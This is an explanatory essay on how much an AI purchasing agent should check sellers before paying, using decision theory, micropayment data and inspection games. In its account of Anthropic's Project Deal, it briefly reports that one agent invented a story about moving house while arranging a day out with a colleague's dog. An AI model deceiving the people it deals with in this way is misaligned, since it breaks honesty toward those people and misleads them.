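# How much should an AI agent check a counterparty before a transaction?

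## What does an agent check before it deals with a stranger?

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, a search service or a payment account. Some agents now spend money for a firm or a household, which sets a goal and a budget and leaves the agent to find sellers, compare offers and pay. The *principal* is the person or organisation for whom the agent acts and whose money is at risk. The *counterparty* is the person, firm or agent on the other side of the transaction. Economists have long used the word "agent" for people who act on behalf of others, such as brokers and asset managers. Gong (2026) points out in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that the legal principal is still a human or an institution, however much of the work the software does.

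*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agentic commerce, distinguishes four levels of agent autonomy. At level 0, the agent only advises. At level 1, it carries out pre-approved kinds of transaction within strict limits, and humans approve exceptions. At level 2, it buys broadly within a policy that humans review from time to time. At level 3, humans set only goals and constraints. From level 2 upwards, nobody reviews individual purchases before payment, so the agent has to decide for itself how much to find out about the seller.

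A *check* is any step that takes time, money or effort and gives evidence about a counterparty or its terms before the agent commits. Asking the principal is a check, and it often takes a lot of time or effort. *Vetting* means all the checks an agent makes on one counterparty. The *stake* (S) is the amount at risk in one transaction, and the *exposure* is the total at risk with one counterparty over all linked transactions. Exposure can be much larger than the stake. An agent that sends 100,000 requests to a data seller at $0.007 each has a stake of less than a cent in each request, but its exposure is $700. The stake can also exceed the price, as when an agent buys a market quote for a fraction of a cent and places a large order based on it.

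### Trade among colleagues

In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic let its Claude models buy and sell belongings for 69 of its employees for a week. Claude interviewed each participant about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings on the company's Slack, haggled in ordinary language and closed deals without asking their humans for approval. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel and honoured the results of one run. In that run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The median price across all four runs was $12.

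The agents could do without vetting because everyone on the channel was a colleague and the budget kept the sums small. Participants also swapped the goods in person, and Anthropic settled the money afterwards, so anyone who had sold a snowboard that did not exist would have had to explain this to a coworker at the exchange. Anthropic writes that it did not make the market especially adversarial, and adds in a footnote that the absence of human sign-off does not reflect how it thinks agents should operate in the real world.

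Some things still went wrong. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another, arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, made up a story about moving house. The same broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when the larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, acted for the seller, and for $38 when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Yet participants rated the fairness of deals by the two models almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is the middle. So knowing the other side personally did not help participants tell whether they had got a good price.

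An agent dealing with strangers lacks the protection it has in a workplace. A dishonest seller can disappear after payment and come back under another name. The seller may be only a web page that somebody put up that morning. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reported in late November that scammers use AI to produce convincing copies of real shops, and that shopping agents often fail to tell them from the originals.

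For example, a small firm's purchasing agent, working at level 2, might have three things to buy, each from a seller it has never dealt with. The first is a data request for $0.007, payable in a digital token. The second is a $40 cable, payable by card. The third is a $12,000 order of laptops, and the seller wants a bank transfer before shipping. The laptop order costs about 1.7 million times as much as the data request, so the same vetting probably wouldn't suit both.

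### One purchase from search to dispute

The data request is the easiest to follow because the whole purchase can take seconds. *Pay with x402*, from the search company Exa, lists a web search at $0.007. The price data company CoinGecko charges agents $0.005 a request. Both companies take payment through x402, a protocol for paying per web request in USDC, a token that stands for one US dollar.

The agent starts by finding a seller, usually in a catalogue. A simple check is useful even at this stage, because many listings are dead. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent one unpaid request to each of 910 hosts in the main x402 catalogue, and only 474 replied with a working demand for payment.

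That reply is the quote. Exa's quote contains the amount, the token, the payment network, the recipient's address and a time limit of 60 seconds. The agent can compare the price with other sellers' prices and with its own budget, and the address with any it has on file. *SoK*, a survey of payments between agents (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), divides a purchase into discovery, authorization, execution and accounting. The budget check belongs to authorization. A spending limit protects the principal from an agent that overspends, but it gives no evidence about the seller.

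Next the agent signs the payment and repeats its request. Exa starts work at once but withholds the results until the payment has settled. This protects Exa from delivering unpaid work, but the buyer has to pay before seeing any results. Exa also sets the price from the request's parameters, however many results it returns.

The agent can test the data only after it has paid and the data has arrived. It can then check whether the format is right, whether the figures are recent, and whether they agree with a second source. Zhang and colleagues list this separation of payment from service among the field's main unsolved problems.

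If the data is worthless, the agent may not be able to get its money back. Coinbase's *FAQ* on x402, a protocol the company developed, describes the protocol's two standard kinds of payment as "irreversible once executed", so the agent gets a refund only if the seller chooses to send one. At $0.007, the agent can accept the loss and not buy there again. Buying the cable or the laptops involves the same steps, but days pass between payment and delivery, which leaves more time for checks and also for the seller to disappear.

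### Five questions

The question "Is this seller verified?" tends to combine five different questions, and a good answer to one provides very little evidence about the others.

**Is this party who it claims to be?** The usual check is a digital signature, which shows that the sender holds a particular secret key. The check is quick. According to *Ed25519*, the project page of a well-known signature scheme, verifying one signature takes 273,364 processor cycles on chips from around 2009, or about a tenth of a millisecond at 2.4 GHz. But the key may prove little about its holder. Let's Encrypt (2015), which issues certificates for secure websites, explained that its basic certificate ties a key to a domain and carries no information about who runs the site, its reputation or its safety, so a fake shop can have a valid one.

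Bank transfers offer a slightly stronger check. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) describes a service that payment providers must offer free on transfers in euro. The payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether the name fits the account, and the result is a match, a close match, no match or "verification not possible". If the payer carries on after a close match or no match, the money still goes to the account number given, and the provider is not liable for a misdirected payment. The service catches a swapped account number, but not a cheat who opened an account in their own company's name.

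**Is it authorised?** A real salesperson may have no power to offer a 30% discount, and a seller's agent may have gone beyond its instructions. The seller has the same worry about the buyer's agent. GLEIF (2026), the foundation behind a global system of company identifiers, argues that existing law can already allocate liability in these cases, but that practical ways to prove delegated authority are missing. The natural thing to check is a *mandate*, a signed record of what a principal has authorised an agent to buy or pay. Checking a mandate's signature takes no more effort than checking any other signature, but without a mandate somebody has to phone the firm.

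**Has it behaved well before?** An agent can look for reviews and complaints, buy a credit report or read the seller's payment history. Zhang and colleagues describe services that rank sellers by payment flows, treating each payment as a kind of endorsement. Research on x402 payments gives reason for caution about such rankings. Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million of these payments over 280 days on Base, the blockchain that carries most of them. About 21% were fictitious, meaning that wallets paid themselves or money went round a closed loop. Another 64% stayed inside clusters of wallets with linked funding. Each cluster doesn't necessarily have a single owner, since a platform that holds wallets for many customers can leave the same trace, but a buyer can't treat these payments as evidence of satisfied customers either. A long history is also very cheap to fake, because Ling and colleagues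 estimate that network fees for the entire record came to about $355,583, roughly a quarter of a cent per payment, and the intermediaries that relay the payments covered those fees.

An honest newcomer has hardly any record to check. Even among the 624 catalogue sellers that had ever received a payment, the median had earned $3.96 in total.

**Are its terms fair?** The agent compares prices and checks the delivery date, the right of return, and whether a single purchase starts a subscription. A seller can be who it claims to be and have a clean history, yet still charge double the going price. Three paid searches for rival offers cost about two cents.

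**Did it deliver?** An agent that pays up front can't check this beforehand, so the remedy is to delay the payment or its release. Mao and colleagues describe an escrow design in which a neutral account holds the money while a separate evaluator agent compares the goods or data with the agreed terms. The money then goes to the seller or back to the buyer. They add that the evaluator becomes a new target for attack. For the laptops, the evaluator could be an employee who opens the boxes.

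The table gives rough costs for these checks. Figures marked with an asterisk are illustrative and assume that an employee's time costs $60 an hour.

| Question | Typical check | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is it? | Signature test | Practically zero | 0.1 milliseconds |
| Who is it? | Match of payee name and bank account | Free on euro transfers | Seconds* |
| Is it authorised? | Signature test on a mandate | Practically zero | 0.1 milliseconds |
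| Is it authorised? | Call to the seller's firm | $10* | 10 minutes* |
| How has it behaved? | One web search for complaints | $0.007 | Seconds* |
| How has it behaved? | Credit report | $30* | Minutes* |
| Are the terms fair? | Three searches for rival offers | $0.02 | Seconds* |
| Did it deliver? | Inspection before release of payment | $30* | 30 minutes* |
| Any of the five | Call to the principal | $5* | 5 minutes, plus the wait* |

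One web search about the data seller costs as much as the data. A call to the principal costs about 700 times the price of the data, an eighth of the price of the cable, and 0.04% of the price of the laptop order. Which checks to make also depends on how common cheats are and how well each check finds them.

An agent can also call its principal, who may know that the firm has bought from this seller before, or that nobody needs a cable. Often, though, the principal knows no more about an unfamiliar web shop than the agent does. The five-minute call then shifts responsibility to the principal but produces little evidence.

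### Two ways to be wrong

After its checks, the agent can still accept a dishonest counterparty or reject an honest one. Two rates measure how well a check prevents these errors. The *detection rate* (d) is the share of dishonest counterparties that the check flags, and the *false-alarm rate* (f) is the share of honest counterparties that it flags.

Suppose 20 of every 1,000 sellers are cheats, and a check flags 90% of cheats and 5% of honest sellers. It would flag 18 cheats and 49 honest sellers. If an agent refused everyone flagged, almost three quarters of the sellers it turned away would be honest. It can instead treat a flag as a reason to run a second, better check.

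The errors also differ in cost. Rejecting an honest cable seller costs the firm what it would have gained from the deal. If the next cheapest cable is $46, the firm pays $6 more and has to search again. Accepting a cheat costs it the full $40, less anything it can recover.

How much the agent can get back depends on the payment method. McKenzie's *Finality does not exist in payments* argues that finality is a matter of degree. A wire transfer is more final than a card payment, but banks do reverse wires, often after a short phone call between staff who agree that somebody made a mistake. Even a Bitcoin transfer can be undone in part, and McKenzie cites one of $70 million from 2016 that the US government partly reversed in 2022. Nobody will make that effort over a cable, or probably over $12,000 worth of laptops, so for the agent's purposes some payments are irreversible, meaning that the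 payer cannot recall or dispute them once they have settled.

Suppose, for illustration, that a card dispute recovers the money from a cheating cable seller four times in five. The expected cost of accepting the cheat is then $8, compared with $40 if the payment is irreversible. Rejecting an honest seller costs $6 with either payment method. McKenzie credits the reversibility of card payments with much of strangers' willingness to trade online.

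It is less clear whether that protection carries over to purchases made by agents. KSL's October 2026 report *Your AI can shop for you* notes that US rules let consumers challenge unauthorised card charges and certain billing errors. But if the customer authorised an agent to buy and the agent misunderstood, banks hold that the customer may be liable for the charge. So a card may still help the firm if the cable never arrives, but may not help if the agent ordered the wrong cable from an honest shop.

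## How much checking is a transaction worth?

A check is worth doing only if its result might change what the agent does. An agent that would buy a cable whatever a search turned up gains nothing from the search, however accurate it is. The *value of information* is the expected gain from deciding after seeing a piece of evidence instead of before, and an agent should never spend more than that on a check.

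Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer of Harvard Business School worked out much of the mathematics in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). In *Decision Analysis*, Raiffa (2002) recalls that Schlaifer read the standard works on statistics and decided they were wrong to separate the study of uncertainty from business decisions. Raiffa drew decisions under uncertainty for his students as a tree with four moves: the decision maker chooses an experiment, sees the outcome, chooses an act and then learns the truth. A purchasing agent likewise picks a check, sees whether it raises a flag, pays or refuses, and later finds out whether the laptops arrive.

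In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard of Stanford asked how much a construction company should pay to learn the lowest rival bid before it makes its own. The most it should pay is the difference between its expected profit when it knows that bid and its expected profit when it has to guess. *Sequential Decisions*, a set of lecture notes, shows that waiting for free evidence is strictly better than deciding now, provided the evidence might change the decision. Real checks cost money and take time, so an agent needs to know how much it would gain from them.

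### What certainty would be worth

The *fraud probability* (q) is the agent's estimate, before any check, of the probability that the counterparty will cheat. If the agent accepts a deal with stake S, it loses aS if the counterparty cheats and gains bS if the counterparty is honest. If it refuses, it gains and loses nothing. Accepting is therefore worth (1 − q)bS − qaS on average, and the agent should accept without any check when q is below b/(a + b).

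Unless stated otherwise, the examples below use these illustrative values: one seller in a hundred is a cheat (q = 1%), a cheat takes the whole stake (a = 1), and an honest deal gains the principal a tenth of the stake (b = 0.1). With these values of a and b, the agent should accept an unchecked seller as long as q is below 1/11, or about 9.1%.

Suppose the agent could learn for certain whether the seller is honest. If it would otherwise accept the deal, it now avoids cheats, which saves it qaS on average. If it would otherwise refuse, it now accepts honest deals, which gains it (1 − q)bS on average. Perfect information is worth the smaller of these two amounts, because the agent's default choice already avoids the larger loss.

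For the $12,000 laptop order, perfect information about the seller is worth $120, so no check on that seller is worth more. For the $0.007 data request, perfect information is worth 0.007 cents.

### When an imperfect check pays

Suppose the agent would otherwise accept, and it refuses everyone an imperfect check flags. Catching cheats at the detection rate d saves qdaS on average, and turning away honest sellers at the false-alarm rate f loses (1 − q)fbS. If the check costs c, it pays when

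S(qda − (1 − q)fb) > c.

If a check catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest sellers, it saves on average 0.9% of the stake by catching cheats and loses 0.495% by turning away honest sellers, so false alarms cancel more than half of the savings. The net gain is 0.405% of the stake, which makes a $1 check worth running on stakes above about $247 and a one-cent check on stakes above about $2.47.

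With a false-alarm rate of 10%, refusing every flagged seller loses 0.99% of the stake and saves only 0.9%. Even if the check is free, this policy loses money at any stake, because the savings and the losses grow in proportion. By Bayes' rule, only 8.3% of flagged sellers are cheats, which is below the 9.1% at which the agent should start refusing, so the agent should still buy from a flagged seller.

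A flag should therefore change the decision only if d/f is greater than (1 − q)b/(qa), which is 9.9 here. The first check meets this condition with a ratio of 18, but the second does not, with a ratio of 9. When cheats are rare, a low false-alarm rate matters more than catching the last few cheats.

### The three purchases

For the laptops, the better check is worth $48.60. A $30 credit report or a $10 call to the seller's firm would be worth its price if it had those error rates. Doing both at once is harder to justify, since the second check mostly repeats the first.

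For the cable, b is 0.15, given the $6 loss from refusing an honest seller, and a is 0.2, given the card disputes assumed earlier. The check saves 7 cents by catching cheats but loses 30 cents by turning away honest sellers, so the agent should pay by card and skip the check. A $0.007 web search would be worth making only if it wrongly flagged fewer than about one honest seller in 90.

For a single data request, a check is worth about 0.003 cents, and a web search costs roughly 250 times that. If the firm plans to send 50,000 requests to the same seller, its exposure is $350 and the check is worth $1.42, so a $1 check is worthwhile. A web search that costs the same as one request is worthwhile if the firm plans at least 247 requests.

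This assumes the agent could make all 50,000 requests without noticing the fraud. If it compares the first ten answers with a second source and stops when they disagree, it risks only seven cents on a seller whose data is plainly false. The full $350 is at risk if the agent pays in advance, or if the price data is wrong in a way that is hard to spot, such as being a few minutes old.

Designers of payment systems have had a similar problem with fees. *A Survey of Probabilistic Micropayment Schemes* covers systems that, for example, give a seller a one-in-a-hundred chance of a dollar instead of a cent. Most payments then need no settlement, and the cost of settling the rest is spread over all of them, even those between different buyers and sellers. The cost of a check spreads less widely, because evidence about one data seller is little help in judging the next.

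### How effort grows with the stake

An agent can also decide how thoroughly to check a counterparty. It might read one page of reviews or twenty, or call one former customer or five. The first few checks usually catch the clumsy cheats, and later checks catch fewer cheats.

Suppose the agent spends e dollars on vetting, and the share of cheats that slip through falls as exp(−ke), where k measures how productive each dollar is. Leaving false alarms aside, the expected cost of fraud and vetting together is

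qaS·exp(−ke) + e.

The agent should keep spending until the next dollar of vetting saves exactly one dollar of fraud, which happens when kqaS·exp(−ke) = 1. Solving for e gives the best effort:

e = ln(kqaS)/k.

If kqaS is below 1, the first dollar of vetting prevents less than a dollar of expected loss, so the best amount to spend on vetting is zero. Above 1, each tenfold rise in the stake adds ln(10)/k to that amount. The table uses k = 0.1, so every $10 of vetting removes about 63% of the remaining fraud.

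| Stake | Expected fraud loss without vetting | Best effort | Effort as a share of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10 | $0 | 0% |
| $12,000 | $120 | $25 | 0.2% |
| $120,000 | $1,200 | $48 | 0.04% |
| $1,200,000 | $12,000 | $71 | 0.006% |

At the best level of checking, the expected fraud loss that remains is 1/k, or $10, whatever the stake. For a deal a hundred times larger, the agent should therefore accept only a hundredth of the chance of being cheated, which costs an extra $46 in checking.

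The exponential curve is an assumption, but it has some theory behind it. Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, studied a buyer who can purchase any number of independent signals of the same kind at a fixed price each. They proved that after n signals the remaining gap to perfect information shrinks roughly as ρⁿ/√n, where ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower for better signals. When signals are cheap compared with what is at stake, the number worth buying grows with the logarithm of the stake. For a check with d = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the same formula gives a ρ of about 0.52, so each independent repeat eventually removes about half of the remaining loss. (Their exact theorem covers graded signals and not simple flags, but the exponential rate is the same.)

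This rules out the common rule of thumb of spending a fixed percentage of the deal on due diligence, which either neglects small deals or wastes a lot of money on large ones. Moscarini and Smith also show that a buyer with better signals should buy fewer of them, because the truth comes out sooner. When there are many possibilities to tell apart, they find that the two hardest to distinguish determine the value of a large sample. On a very large deal, then, most of the vetting should go into telling an honest seller from the best-disguised cheat, and rechecking the spelling on the website is little help with that.

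The formula is less reliable for small amounts of effort. Moscarini and Smith cite an argument by Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz that, under certain smoothness conditions, the first bit of information is worth nothing. A weak hint about a seller the agent would accept anyway doesn't change the decision, just as the check with a 10% false-alarm rate didn't. In practice, the best amount of effort probably jumps from zero to something substantial.

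### Stopping when the evidence suffices

Moscarini and Smith's buyer decides in advance how many signals to purchase. An agent can usually do better by looking at each result before deciding whether to buy another signal. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to do this during the Second World War, when the US military needed to inspect supplies without testing more items than necessary.

Wald's sequential test keeps a running ratio of how likely the evidence is under each of two hypotheses. The tester sets an upper and a lower limit beforehand and takes observations until the ratio crosses one of them. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

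In the laptop example, the odds that the seller is a cheat start at 1 to 99. With the better check, a clean result multiplies the odds by about 0.105 and a flag multiplies them by 18. After one clean result, the probability of fraud is about 0.1%, and the agent should pay without checking again because another $30 check would cost more than it could save. After one flag, the probability is 15% and the agent would refuse by default. A second independent check is then worth $780 because it may allow a deal with an honest seller to go ahead. The agent should therefore spend most of its vetting budget on the 6% or so of sellers whom the first check flags.

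The check with the 10% false-alarm rate can also become worthwhile if the agent repeats it only after a flag and refuses only after two flags. This procedure catches 81% of cheats and wrongly refuses 1% of honest sellers. If each run costs $1, it pays for itself at stakes above about $156, compared with $247 for a single run of the better check.

These figures hold only if the two checks make mistakes independently. An honest shop that opened last month may fail both a search for reviews and a credit report because it is new, in which case the second failure adds very little information. A call to a supplier or a small test order would be a better second step than another search for reviews.

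### What matters besides the amount

The value of a check depends on the fraud probability q at least as much as on the stake, and it doesn't always rise with q. If q is so high that the agent would refuse the transaction without a check, the check helps by clearing honest sellers, and it is worth its cost when S((1 − q)(1 − f)b − q(1 − d)a) > c. The table uses the rule that fits each case, for a $1 check with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate.

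| Fraud probability | Choice without a check | The $1 check pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Accept | Never |
| 1% | Accept | $247 |
| 2% | Accept | $76 |
| 5% | Accept | $25 |
| 10% | Refuse | $13 |
| 20% | Refuse | $18 |
| 50% | Refuse | Never |

The check is most useful when about 9.1% of counterparties are cheats, where the agent is close to indifferent between buying and walking away. At 0.5%, nearly every flag is a false alarm, and at 50%, too many cheats pass the check for the agent to trust a clean result.

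Reversibility lowers a. If the laptop seller accepted a card, and disputes recovered the money four times in five, the firm's expected fraud loss would fall from $120 to $24. That $96 saving is more than the firm gains from the check, and it doesn't require turning away any honest sellers. The protection is worth no more than $96, however, and a 2% card surcharge on the laptops would cost $240. Fraud can also cost the firm more than the purchase price, making a greater than 1, for example if ten new employees start on Monday and have nothing to work on.

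Repeat dealings spread the cost of a check over many purchases, as with the data seller, and they also produce evidence about the counterparty. *A Survey of Trust in Internet Applications* (Grandison and Sloman, 2000) describes a customer who is wary of a provider at first and comes to trust it after a period of good service. According to the survey, the trust-management software of the time could not represent this change. Programmers typically wrote in a fixed evaluation, often at the start of a session, and the software did not monitor the relationship afterwards or learn from it. An agent that records its purchases can avoid this mistake fairly easily. It should lower q after each good delivery, though by less if the earlier deals were too small to be worth cheating on.

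That qualification matters because fraud tends to concentrate on large deals. Building a fake shop costs about the same whether it offers cables or laptops. Suppose a marketplace handles 1,000 deals, of which 20 are large, and 10 of the 1,000 are fraudulent, for an average fraud rate of 1%. If two of the frauds are among the large deals, the rate there is 10%, and the agent should refuse unchecked sellers in large deals by default. Even a rise from 1% to 2% makes the check on the laptop seller worth $157 instead of $49. When q rises with S, the value of checking grows faster than the stake, and an agent that uses the average rate in the logarithmic rule will put too little effort into checking large deals.

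### An early scheme for online shops

In *Trust Metrics, Models and Protocols for Electronic Commerce Transactions*, Manchala (1998) proposed that the parties to a transaction decide how much to verify from measurable variables. *A Fuzzy Trust Model for E-Commerce*, by Nefti, Meziane and Kasiran, lists these as the cost of the transaction, the transaction history, customer loyalty, indemnity and spending patterns. Each variable gets a verbal label instead of a number. The scheme then plots two related variables, such as cost and history, in a "trust matrix" and marks out a "trust zone". A cheap purchase by a customer with an excellent record falls inside the zone and needs little verification, while an expensive purchase by a customer with a poor record needs a lot.

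Most of these variables have a counterpart in the check rule. The cost of the transaction is roughly S. History, loyalty and spending patterns are evidence about q. Indemnity, where somebody else covers the loss, lowers a. But the matrix omits the check's cost and error rates, so it can rank transactions by how much they deserve checking without showing whether a particular check is worth making.

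Nefti and colleagues raise other objections. They find it unclear which variables a user should start with, how a computer would establish that two variables are related, and whether the method still works when it has to merge large matrices. Their alternative scores a seller's website on twelve items, including a postal address, third-party endorsement, a warranty and customer comments, and combines the scores into a single trust index. The purchase amount isn't one of the items, so a shop gets the same index whether the customer wants a cable or $12,000 worth of laptops. This loses the best feature of Manchala's scheme. They also cite a break-even condition, under which a consumer is indifferent when the gain equals the risk times the loss. A consumer can use that condition to decide whether to buy, but not to decide how much checking to do first.

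### When the fraud probability is unknown

No agent knows q, which is an obvious objection to all this. The seller may have opened three weeks ago, and nobody publishes fraud rates for laptop shops that want bank transfers. Raiffa and Schlaifer heard the same complaint from statisticians who thought that judgmental probabilities had no place in science. Raiffa quotes the statistician Jimmy Savage's answer: "Better to construct a building on shifting sands than on a void." The critics did get some support when Raiffa and Schlaifer collected such probabilities from engineers and marketing specialists at DuPont and Ford. The experts gave ranges that should have contained the true value half the time, but did so only about a third of the time.

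The agent often doesn't need to know the exact value of q to decide whether to check. For the cable bought by card, perfect information is worth at most $3.43 at any fraud probability, so a $5 call to the principal isn't worth making as a fraud check. For a single data request, a web search that costs as much as the data isn't worth running at any value of q. For the laptops, a $30 check with the better error rates is worth buying once q is above about 0.8%. The agent then only has to judge whether strangers who ask for a transfer before shipping cheat more often than one time in 120, which it may well be able to do.

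Moderate errors in q also cost little when the agent chooses its effort by the logarithmic rule. If the true value for the laptop seller is 1%, an agent that believes it is 0.5% spends too little on vetting and loses about $3 on average, while one that believes it is 2% spends too much and loses about $2. Larger errors cost more, especially when the estimate is too low. An estimate of 0.1% costs the firm $67, compared with $14 for an estimate of 10%. An agent that is very unsure of q should therefore lean towards a higher value when it sets its vetting effort.

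The calculation itself also takes effort. *Micropayments and Mental Transaction Costs* argues that the mental work of deciding, not the cost of processing a payment, is the main limit on how finely sellers can divide their prices. People don't want to think about whether a web page is worth half a cent. Software can make such decisions much more cheaply, but the computation still costs money. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens (the word fragments a language model produces), a thousand tokens of reasoning cost one cent, which is more than the data request costs. The check on that request was worth 0.003 cents, enough to buy about three tokens.

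Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald addressed this problem in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), where metareasoning means reasoning about how much to reason. They treat each computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the final choice minus the loss caused by the delay. A program should keep computing only while that value is positive. Calculating the value exactly could take longer than the computation it is meant to regulate, so they use estimates that are quick to compute. One of their shortcuts is to evaluate the next computation as if the program had to act immediately afterwards.

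The shortcut of looking only one check ahead can make an agent give up too early. Suppose two independent $30 checks have both flagged the laptop seller, which puts the probability of fraud at 77%. One more check seems worthless because the agent would still refuse after a single clean result. But two clean results in a row would change its decision, and the chance of getting them is worth about $161, for an expected cost of $39. Such cases are rare enough that a simple method may still be best overall, and the principal can ask for more checking of the flagged sellers who matter most.

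For routine purchases, somebody can work out the appropriate checks once, in advance, and store them as *tiers*, bands of stakes or risk that each have one set of checks. The agent then only has to look up the tier. With the illustrative values and the better error rates, it would make only practically free checks, such as signature tests, below about $2.50. It would add one-cent checks from there, dollar checks from about $250, and a $30 credit report from about $7,400.

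Tiers can be coarse because the best effort changes slowly as the stake grows. Under the logarithmic rule with k = 0.1, suppose one tier covers every stake from $10,000 to $100,000 and sets the effort at about $35. The firm then loses about $5 per deal at the bottom of the tier and $10 at the top, compared with calculating the effort exactly for each deal. These figures assume that the tiers don't affect how sellers behave, but a cheat who knows that stricter checks begin at $10,000 can ask for $9,900.

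## What changes when the counterparty can adapt to the rule?

Suppose a purchasing agent runs a $1 check on every order of $247 or more, because on smaller orders the check costs more than it saves. A dishonest seller who knows this can bill $12,000 worth of laptops as sixty orders of $200, and the agent will pay them all without checking any. Dividing a large transaction into smaller ones to stay under a threshold is called *splitting*. Money-laundering law calls it structuring and forbids it.

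A dishonest counterparty can find the threshold without inside information by sending invoices of different sizes and noting which ones prompt questions. If many firms run the same purchasing software, the threshold found at one firm works on all of them.

The agent can fix this by comparing the threshold with its total exposure to the seller instead of with each order. Exposure here means everything the agent has paid for and not yet received, across all invoices and payment methods. After one unchecked order of $200, a second $200 order would bring the exposure to $400, so the agent runs the check before paying for it. However finely the seller divides the bill, it cannot take $247 or more without a check.

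If a check depends on how much the agent spends with each seller, a seller can avoid it by opening sixty shops and selling $200 worth of goods through each. A shared bank account or source of funds may reveal that the shops are linked, but unrelated customers of the same payment platform can look linked too. A better defence is for the agent to limit its total spending on unchecked sellers for each purchase. The agent knows it is buying $12,000 worth of laptops, so it can apply the limit to the whole purchase, whatever names are on the invoices.

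Adding up a firm's exposure to each counterparty doesn't stop one cheat from taking $200 from each of sixty firms, because no single firm's exposure exceeds $200. If cheats concentrate below the threshold and the fraud probability there rises from 1% to 5%, the $1 check becomes worthwhile for transactions of about $25 or more. Once agents lower the threshold to $25, cheats can switch to $24 transactions.

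### Checking at random

Game theorists call this an inspection game. The agent decides whether to check, the counterparty decides whether to cheat, and neither sees the other's choice first. If the agent always checks, cheaters stay away and the checks find nothing, but they come back if it never checks. The agent does best by checking unpredictably, just often enough to make cheating unprofitable.

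Take a seller that could cheat on an order with stake S. If the agent doesn't check, the cheat gains S. If the agent does check, and the check always works, the cheat gains nothing and loses F, which might be a deposit or the profit from future sales. When the agent checks with probability p, cheating earns (1 − p)S − pF on average. That is zero or less when

p ≥ S/(S + F).

Real checks miss some cheats. With detection rate d, the agent catches a cheat with probability pd, so the required check rate rises to S/(d(S + F)). A rate can't exceed 100%, so no amount of checking deters fraud when S is above

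dF/(1 − d).

This is a cap on exposure. For F = $100 and a check that catches 90% of cheats, it is $900.

| Stake | Check rate needed if the check catches every cheat | Check rate needed if it catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| $100 | 50% | 56% |
| $900 | 90% | 100% |
| $10,000 | 99% | No rate is enough |

Above the cap, cheating is profitable even if the agent checks every time, though a check can still be worth making because it catches some cheats. To deter fraud on the $12,000 laptop order with the 90% check, F would have to be at least $1,333.

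Random checks also make splitting unprofitable if the agent stops buying once it catches the seller. On $200 orders, with F = $100 and a perfect check, the agent checks two orders in three. A cheat who sends sixty such orders collects $100 on average before the first check, then loses $100 when caught, and so breaks even on average.

Deterrence can justify a check that costs more than it saves by catching cheats. On a $100 order, the $1 check with a 5% false-alarm rate saves only about 40 cents by filtering. If the agent instead runs it on 56% of such orders, it spends an average of 56 cents per order on checks and loses another 28 cents by turning away honest sellers. This prevents an expected fraud loss of $1 per order if every would-be cheat works out that cheating isn't worthwhile and stays away.

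Random checks matter for the data seller too. An agent that compares only the first ten answers with a second source will catch a careless cheat, but a seller that has learned this pattern can send ten good answers and then 49,990 bad ones. Testing one answer in a thousand at random costs about 35 cents over 50,000 requests. A seller that turns dishonest then gets paid for about a thousand bad answers on average before a test catches it, which costs the firm $7 instead of $350.

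The formula optimistically assumes that the cheat knows roughly how often the agent checks and cares only about average profit, and that somebody can collect F. It also assumes that the cheat can't predict which orders the agent will check, so the agent should choose them with a random number generator rather than its own suspicions. The formula is slightly too strict because it leaves out the profit from delivering honestly. If a seller would earn $10 by honestly filling a $100 order, the agent needs to check only 45% of orders to deter cheating, rather than 50%, assuming the check is perfect.

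False alarms are a bigger problem. If every flag cost the seller F, honest sellers in the $100 example would lose $2.78 per order on average, more than a quarter of a $10 profit. So a flag should lead to a second check before anyone imposes a penalty.

The agent also has to commit to random checks if it wants to keep fraud near zero. Once the checks have driven the cheats away, q is close to zero, and an agent that recalculates the value of each check will stop checking. If sellers expect this, some will cheat. With a perfect $1 check and $100 orders, fraud settles at about 1%, the rate at which a check saves as much as it costs on average. A larger penalty for cheating then lets the agent check less often but doesn't reduce fraud, because the 1% depends only on the amount at stake and the cost of the check.

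Tax authorities have the same difficulty, since audits are a waste once everyone is honest. *Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee, 1989) showed that a government that can't bind itself to an audit policy can do as well as one that can, by delegating the policy to a manager and paying the manager according to publicly observable totals. A firm can more simply fix the check rate in the agent's software, so that the agent can't change it from order to order. Sellers still need some reason to believe the rate the firm states.

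### Checking what the other side reports

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies a related problem in finance and insurance. Two parties share a risk, but only one, the insider, can see how large its income is. The other can find out only through a costly audit. The contract fixes in advance when an audit takes place and how much the insider pays. When there is no audit, the payment has to be constant, because an insider with a choice of amounts would always pay the smallest.

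Townsend found that the best contracts with fixed audit rules call for an audit only when income is low. They look like ordinary debt, in which a borrower either pays the agreed sum or declares bankruptcy and lets the lender inspect its books. A purchasing agent can apply the same idea by checking claims that would cost its principal money. It has little to audit when a supplier delivers on the agreed terms, but it should question a supplier that reports a lost shipment and asks for another $800, even though $800 is small compared with the original order.

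Townsend then showed that random audits can do better than fixed rules. In an example with two possible incomes, the parties start with a contract that requires an audit of every low-income report. They can save money by skipping some of these audits at random, because the remaining risk of an audit still deters an insider with the high income from lying. If losing everything is unboundedly bad for the insider, the audit rate can be very close to zero. The check rate S/(S + F) also shrinks toward zero as F grows.

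Rewards can partly replace penalties. If passing a check earns the seller something it values at R, such as payment a week early, the required rate for a perfect check falls to S/(S + F + R). This is most useful when checks are expensive and the reward costs the buyer little.

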